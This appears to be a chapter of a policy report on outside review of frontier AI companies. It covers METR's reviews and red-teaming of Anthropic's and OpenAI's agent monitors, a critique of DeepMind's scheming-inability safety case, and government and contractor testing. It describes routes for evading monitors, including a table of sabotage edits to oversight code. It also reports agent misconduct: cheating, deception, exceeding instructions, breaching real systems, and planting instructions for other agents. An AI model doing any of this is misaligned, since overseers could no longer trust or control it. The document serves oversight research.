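METR compared Anthropic's risk report with the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, and found that the report left out some employees' initial survey answers. The report said that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, a total of 31%. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up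 might have put pressure on them but could not tell how much.

The private correspondence sometimes lowered METR's confidence. Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task unnoticed, and disclosed that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. METR also recommended that Anthropic increase monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly 100%.

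During this pilot, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review. It did not use this right, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor issue. But while a company has such a right, the public cannot know whether it has suppressed an unfavourable review. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

In May 2026 METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic document, the section of its February risk report about models that automate research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. In one survey summary, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"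 section* (2026), neither the report nor the review applies to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board, could have requested an external review but had not. METR later read the public and private versions of the report during a longer study of Anthropic's internal data. In November, it concluded that the public version "overall understates" how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

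Redactions limited readers more this time than in 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that METR's published report omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both points may be right, but the public still has to rely on METR's word about unpublished evidence.

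### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme (covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend) well enough to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of that argument. The reviewers had much less help from DeepMind than METR had from Anthropic. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

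The six reviewers came from City St George's (University of London), SaferAI and the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for safety-critical engineering that Bloomfield helped develop. Reviewers using it separate a document into claims, arguments and evidence, then search each step for "defeaters", reasons why the step might fail. The six first read the case independently so that they would not all adopt the same view. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for evidence that its system is safe.

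Let *H* be severe harm caused by a misaligned model, *S* stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *A* basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of the model's own circumstances. DeepMind's argument then has this form:

1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause *H*.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The reviewers disputed the first premise by arguing that the surrounding system can supply an ability the model lacks. A prompt may contain facts the model would otherwise have to infer, and software that lets an agent chain many steps may hide a plan, because each step looks harmless on its own. If either ability alone can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

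The second premise relied on tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model could also fail a test on purpose, which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

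The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had tested only the product. Industries such as aviation also require evidence about the organisation, including how it controls changes and who can veto a release. This objection depends on the document's purpose. The reviewers judged it as support for a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as exploratory research. A research paper would not need organisational evidence such as a hazard log, but the reviewers' criticism of the two premises applies either way.

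### When AI helps build its own oversight

DeepMind based its stealth threshold on a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. Barrett and colleagues found no threat modelling or worked examples supporting this reasoning.

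The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Ordinary controls let both changes through, so nobody needed stealth. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show how much damage one accepted change can do, but not how often a deliberate saboteur would get past review.

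The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI agents work faster than people and can produce more than people can review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake. Companies also have a commercial reason to relax their checks. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

The most serious objection is that oversight may depend on the systems it oversees. DeepMind's engineers use Gemini models to write and review code, which can include monitoring software, access controls and the programs that test model safety. Suppose that one of these models is misaligned. The reviewers describe small changes it could make during routine work:

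| Part of the oversight | Change by the current model | Consequence for a later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code scanner | A search pattern skips certain files | The scanner misses flaws in those files |
| Safety test | A looser scoring threshold | A dangerous model may pass |
| Audit log | An exception to the logging rules | Some actions leave no record |
| Network controls | Slightly wider outbound access | Data can leave by a new route |

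Each change may pass code review, because reviewers usually check that code works and don't expect sabotage from the tool that wrote it. Months later, the company tests a more capable successor with the weakened tools, approves it, and deploys it under the weakened monitors. The company then cites those tests and monitors as evidence in its safety case. This argument is circular because it relies on oversight that is sound only if the earlier model was trustworthy.

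Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, and over a year staff accept ten changes that each lower this rate by two percentage points. The monitor now flags 70%, so its miss rate has tripled from 10% to 30%. If another change has made the test used to evaluate the monitor easier, the company may still measure 90% and report that figure in good faith.

The first model does not need exceptional stealth for this, because there are too many changes for anyone to scrutinize each one closely. The reviewers concede that such deliberate sabotage would probably require situational awareness. Strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked it would therefore still rule out this route, but they found the evidence weak. They rate the route's plausibility as low to moderate and rising, and they do not claim that any model has taken it. In a second route, which requires no misaligned model, staff hand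 more work to AI and may gradually stop understanding the systems they are supposed to control. The reviewers consider this route highly plausible without robust oversight.

DeepMind had anticipated part of this criticism. It acknowledged in the safety case that AI agents may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and work under weaker oversight, but it maintained that the argument would hold in the near future, meaning for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers also understood from DeepMind that it had worded its main claim broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. This assumption makes the argument depend more on oversight and does not resolve the circularity.

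A developer could reply that an earlier safety case had already cleared the model that wrote the monitors. This reply holds only if that case was sound and did not depend on AI-built oversight. At some point, the company needs a check that the models under assessment did not build. The reviewers therefore ask for evidence that the layers of oversight are independent of one another, and for independent verification of the testing software. In related advice, METR recommended that Anthropic use several AI models for important reviews and have people check the results.

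### What reviewers can find on paper

Reviewers can find circular dependence by reading the safety argument, because it is a property of the argument itself. They can also find an undefined term, a premise with no evidence, or a survey summary that conflicts with another document. This requires little cooperation from the company, as the DeepMind team's review showed. If the company cooperates more, reviewers can also prompt it to correct its factual claims, as METR did over the chain of thought.

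Outside reviews of a company's written safety argument cannot find a safeguard that is off when the company does not know it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts one such failure, which Anthropic discovered after publishing its February 2026 risk report. The filters were off when the report came out, and Anthropic had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. METR did not overlook this gap, because its May review covered only the section on automated research. But even a reviewer of the whole report would have had to think to ask about contractors, and Anthropic might then have given a sincere but wrong answer.

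The same limit applies to an agent monitor that has stopped running and to a false record. METR found altered transcripts at OpenAI because it had the transcripts themselves. Someone who had only OpenAI's written account of them would have had nothing to compare it with. Somebody has to test a monitor to learn whether it is running and what it misses. One METR staff member did this at Anthropic over three weeks in early 2026, according to METR (2026).

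## METR's assessments of four AI companies in early 2026

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its agents. He played the role of a misaligned agent and looked for ways to act undetected. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration. According to METR, Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions and gave him feedback throughout.

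Rein found that the monitoring had gaps in coverage and that an agent could make it miss activity it should flag. He called the latter weakness a "single point of failure". Anthropic fixed one fault within a day of its discovery. METR judged that nothing he found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Rein had an advantage over any agent of the time, which helps reconcile these two judgements. He could plan in private, whereas the agents had to write out their reasoning on hard problems, where a monitor could read it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would have been very hard for the models of early 2026 to do what Rein did.

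Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report on his results. Some METR staff received a redacted version, so even these colleagues could not check all of his evidence. The public had only a short announcement until 19 May, when METR published more detailed findings in an appendix to its assessment of four companies. The exercise also produced transcripts containing covert attacks and a small set of test questions about attack strategies. These may be as useful to Anthropic as the individual repairs, because they give it test attacks that its own staff did not write.

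The exercise covered only part of the pipeline. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account of it doesn't mention any assessment of escalation and review, the stages that Anthropic itself had not extensively evaluated. Rein's results are therefore little evidence of whether a correct flag would have reached a person in time. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may be more willing to host one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. Anthropic is unlikely to have found these findings flattering, but other companies may time their reviews to get favourable ones.

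### How METR assessed the four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent would have started a very small rogue deployment if it launched a second copy of itself on the company's computers and left it running after the engineer had ended the task.

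The exchange had six steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought.
2. Each company answered a detailed questionnaire, written by METR, about what the models could do, how staff used AI and how the company monitored it.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. It could redact or anonymise anything about itself.
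5. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication. It made minor edits in response, but the draft was a notice and not a request for approval.
6. METR published the report.

METR needed both access to the models and the companies' answers to its questions. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to set up software on a remote machine, but only the company knows whether its agents have permission to do so and whether a monitor would read the transcript.

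Under this procedure, the companies controlled their confidential facts but had no right to approve METR's conclusions. This was a clear improvement on the terms of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Before anyone had to decide what to make public, the private reports also let METR show its full reasoning to people who could correct it.

### Why METR assessed companies on a schedule

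Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. METR instead assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had a new product. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video explainer from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues for this approach. Companies may use their most capable models internally without selling them, so a test timed to the release would come after the agents had already had access to the company's systems.

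A test of the model also leaves out the company's safeguards. The same model could be fairly safe in a company that restricts its permissions and dangerous in one that gives it an employee's full access. Either company could change those permissions at any time without releasing anything.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. 80,000 Hours therefore overstates the gap in regulation, at least in California, when it says that transparency laws there, in New York and in the European Union cover models only once they go on public sale. But the assessments summarized under SB 53 are the developers' own, so there is still a case for an outside one.

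Findings from scheduled assessments can be out of date by the time an incident happens. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. About a week later, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, one of the early signs before the Hugging Face break-in. When the break-in happened in July, METR's findings described agents and safeguards from about four months earlier, and METR had only tentative plans for another round in late 2026. Charnock and colleagues also note that a predictable date gives a company time to tidy its documents and coach its staff. An evaluator can reduce both problems by returning after a serious incident, as METR did at OpenAI that summer.

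### Means: what the agents could do

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. 80,000 Hours says the conclusion about starting such deployments applies to all four companies.

The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their own progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of four attempts.

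Rein ran a more direct test at Anthropic. He collected 32 ideas for subverting the company's controls, of which a human had judged 16 good and 16 bad, and asked agents to tell which were which. The best agent got 19 of 32 right, or 59%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher in the field scored about 90% on 12 of the questions, which someone guessing would manage about three times in a thousand. The agents showed almost no sign of being able to recognise a good plan, though the test was small and the researcher may have scored well partly because experts share opinions about what makes a good attack.

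This evidence may not stay valid for long. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked. An agent could become more dangerous by learning more about the company, even if its general abilities did not improve.

### Motive: what the agents tried to do

METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. In one case, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its task and widened its margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Secure AI Now's policy newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of the successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

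An agent can have a reason to take extra computing power without seeking power for its own sake. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model through an account with no credit left. The agent reasoned that the scorer would check only its output, so it found a free model online and used that instead. An agent that gets around a shortage this way might, in another setting, start an unauthorised job on its company's computers.

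METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings support a narrower motive than the one 80,000 Hours describes, in which agents could start rogue deployments in pursuit of "their own independent goals". Wanting to finish a task, or appear to, is still enough to motivate a small rogue deployment, but it gives an agent little reason to maintain one for months after the task is over.

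METR collected the 44 incidents from public reports, its own tests and what companies told it privately, and the total does not measure how often such incidents occur. A company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not, so a count by company could make the more careful company look worse.

### Opportunity: what the safeguards would catch

Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of their actions, according to Secure AI Now. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate subcommittee that in many cases agents work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Neither statement gives the share of agent activity that no person reviews,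 but Anthropic's reviewers read about thirty summaries a week, which suggests that the share is very large.

METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but that the monitors varied in quality and an agent could in principle disable or fool them. Rein expected Anthropic's monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack.

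Both halves of that estimate can be true because the chance of detection grows with each harmful action. Suppose a monitor has only a 10% chance of catching each action, independently of the others, and the agent needs 30 such actions to achieve anything serious. The probability that the monitor catches at least one is then 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. After five actions it is only 41%, so the agent would probably complete that many undetected.

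A single point of failure removes this protection. If whatever gets the first action past the monitor works equally well for the next 29, the chances of catching each action are no longer independent, and in the extreme case the overall probability of detection stays at 10% however many actions the agent takes. A fault that affects every action therefore matters much more than ordinary imperfection in the monitor.

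METR was more confident about the upper limit on the danger than about the lower one. It wrote that agents "plausibly" had what they needed to start a small deployment, but it stated without that qualification that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes this conclusion along with METR's warning that the risk "could increase rapidly". METR says the breadth of its evidence let it set the upper limit without caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

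The limit applies only if somebody investigates. In July, OpenAI's agents used their message board for days and broke into another company while nobody at OpenAI was looking for them. METR's conclusion concerned earlier agents and assumed an active search, so the incident does not contradict it. But the reassuring part of that conclusion offers little assurance at a company whose monitoring gives it no reason to start searching.

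### What a comparison across companies adds

Assessing four companies together let METR show that the problem was common to all of them. If it had studied only one, the others could have attributed the problem to that company's poor practice. A joint report also lets METR publish a finding without naming the company it came from, though anonymity is weak protection when there are only four candidates.

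Comparing the companies is also useful, because a regulator or board member could ask why one lacks a safeguard that its rivals have adopted. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use. A company that does not know what its computers are running has little chance of noticing unauthorised agents on them. 80,000 Hours separately compares the companies' rules on access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access and Google DeepMind planned to, but the presenter knew of no such rule at Meta.

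METR tried not to invite such comparisons, partly, it says, because it needs good working relationships with the companies. Comparisons would also have been unfair because the evidence was uneven. Only Anthropic had let an outsider attack its monitoring, so the faults described in most detail in the report are Anthropic's. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding from this that the company is unusually vulnerable. Ranking companies by their number of known faults would penalize Anthropic for allowing the test.

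Some of the answers would have been hard to compare in any case. In the passages Secure AI Now quotes, Anthropic said AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, Google said staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI said AI assistance was "embedded" in daily work. Anthropic described a share of code, Google described a share of tasks, and OpenAI gave no quantity. METR could improve the next round by specifying what each company must count and over what period.

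### What questionnaires and approvals leave out

The three parts of METR's conclusion depend to different degrees on what the companies chose to tell it:

| Part of the conclusion | Evidence METR gathered itself | Evidence the companies supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Benchmarks and open-ended tasks | Accounts of how staff used agents |
| Motive | Cheating in METR's own tests | Private incident reports and information about training |
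| Opportunity | Rein's three weeks at Anthropic, and tests of models without written reasoning | Descriptions of monitoring, model design and the training of chains of thought |

METR's findings about opportunity are the most vulnerable to error. No outsider had attacked the monitors at Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR had to rely much more on the companies' descriptions than it did at Anthropic. Such descriptions can be wrong even when a company is honest. Anthropic hadn't known about the faults Rein discovered, so staff who filled in a questionnaire honestly before he arrived would have described the system as they intended it to work. METR had a similar problem in its 2025 review, when Anthropic corrected an answer about its training only after METR asked for details.

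METR used its access to the raw chains of thought to check some claims about the models, but could not use it to tell whether a monitor was running elsewhere in the company. An evaluator could check that by comparing answers from several employees who had not consulted one another, or by asking for a sample of records. Charnock and colleagues favour combining interviews, documents and direct access to systems so that evaluators can check each kind of evidence against the others.

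Until a company approved the release of some non-public information, it could also withdraw from the pilot without any public record that it had taken part. This option remained open after METR had written the private reports, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself before withdrawing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any companies took part besides the four that finished. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

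The companies' approval of disclosures had a smaller but more certain effect. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that they removed a number of details that supported its main claims, and that it left these cuts unmarked because it judged them less relevant. Both statements can be accurate, but the missing details might have persuaded a reader who doubted one of METR's conclusions, or the reader might have found them weaker than METR thought.

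METR also describes setting a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Such omissions deprive readers of little, but the high bar matters more because it can affect claims that METR was able to defend. METR states on its website, under *Featured Research*, that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It therefore has no fee to lose if a company stops cooperating, but it could not have done this work without that cooperation.

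METR did not have the better publishing terms in all of its later work. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

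### A second exercise, at OpenAI

METR repeated the embedded exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separately from its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Rein again took part, with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documentation, and monitor instructions and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already changing the system while they studied it.

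METR also estimated coverage, which is easy to get wrong in a questionnaire. Between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That leaves 6% to 25% outside the system, at least sixty times the share OpenAI published, which described only internal coding. The wide range suggests that even people with access to the code and the engineers had difficulty determining how much of the traffic the monitors covered.

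The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators had deeper access than the four-company questionnaire had given METR, but readers had less protection because METR could not tell them whether OpenAI had cut something important. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

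## Government institutes and contract testers

METR is a private organisation that works inside a company only by invitation. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also depend on the companies' consent, but they have public funding and can call on national security specialists. In 2025, both found weaknesses in an OpenAI agent that OpenAI had missed. Developers also use private testing companies. In 2026, agents under test at AISI and at a private contractor reached real systems without permission.

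### What a government institute can do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

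Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and some private evaluators get them too. CAISI can also test in classified environments and bring in experts from other agencies through a government taskforce on AI and national security. A private evaluator can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but usually cannot check the model's answers against classified information about weapons.

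These agreements are voluntary. NIST says they cover joint research and evaluations before and after a model's release. It does not mention inspecting the companies' internal monitors for AI agents.

Private testers work under contracts, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of the company's own. OpenAI's testers sign nondisclosure agreements and need the company's written approval before they publish. Anything they produce with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Not tying payment to results meets one of Charnock and colleagues' conditions for independence, but a tester who needs approval to publish does not have full editorial control.

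### The 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web and use other tools on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later tested the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

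CAISI first thought other protections in the product made the flaws unexploitable. Its staff kept working on them and built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If they had stopped at their first judgement, as an evaluator with only a few days might well have done, OpenAI would have had little reason to hurry. OpenAI credits the result to the CAISI team's mix of specialists in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents.

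AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and the model GPT-5, and it continued through the launch of both. OpenAI gave it access to:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed;
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the AI models that monitored for misuse.

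OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or training its classifiers further. It also fixed configuration faults that had kept harmful material from triggering moderation.

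AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice and ban anyone who tried to develop one.

AISI had information and privileges that no ordinary attacker has, so some of the failures it found would be hard for the public to exploit. This difference matters less if the attacker is an AI agent inside the company, which may be able to read code and documents about the monitors.

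Still, both institutes were testing how a public product would stand up to outside attackers and users, and neither examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to VentureBeat, the research organisation FAR.AI, which also tested ChatGPT Agent, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, a potential single point of failure.

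Most of the public detail about the institutes' work came from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both confirm the collaboration and refer readers to the companies' posts. Although the institutes are publicly funded, in this case the public did not get a separate account of what the testers had found.

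### What the institutes have tested in 2026

AISI has continued to attack OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. AISI also measures how well agents attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. When it raised the agents' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so a test with a small budget can badly underestimate an agent's ability.

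Much less is public about CAISI's recent work. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. The center, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In October the data company Scale AI released the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark tests how models handle questions with both harmless and harmful uses, not how agents behave.

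Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Either could happen, but the critics' concern matters more for oversight, because a government tester independent of the developer's managers still answers to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a favourable result.

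The White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework covers agents that companies use only internally.

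### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, runs tests in which models search for hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during these tests. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had none. In one test, the name Irregular had invented for a target company also matched a real website.

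Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had breached, and neither had noticed the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's model attacked the real website that shared the target's name, then found and used credentials to operate it. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Its model, Muse Spark, exploited a security vulnerability in another company's systems, according to a CNN report that Willison quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that this company, too, had a website with the same name as the fictional target.

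Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the other two. Irregular told The Business Times that the breaches by all four developers' models were part of the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). That was about three months after Anthropic's earliest case, in April.

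Google did not announce its cases then, but confirmed them in September after a Wall Street Journal report. It argued that it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped in each case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google had made sure that the three companies knew. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered someone else's systems. ETV Bharat also reports that Anthropic's Claude continued after identifying the companies it was accessing as real, so testers cannot rely on a model to stop itself.

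Irregular says the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, which makes the agents look less dangerous but also suggests that the contractor was less careful. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought that even a tester who followed every existing best practice would probably need new ones.

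### AISI's 122 runs

At AISI, the internet connection was deliberate. Staff wanted agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and they had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. They ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs:

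| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a fresh test. The runs were supposed to be separate tests, but agents could affect later runs through the internet they shared. Most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and files in public places, with instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left behind.

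In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that human vigilance narrowly prevented it in several cases. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. EDRM (2026), a legal-technology organisation, distinguishes acting outside the scope of a task, which AISI's agents did, from escaping a sandbox. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped agents from misusing a connection the testers had given them.

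The activity began on 25 July, three days before the network alert. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in this one. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

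The instructions also contributed to the misbehavior. AISI had told the agents which networks were in scope but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within scope. Other agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, tightening its network controls, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and plans to have METR do an independent review.

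### OpenAI's response

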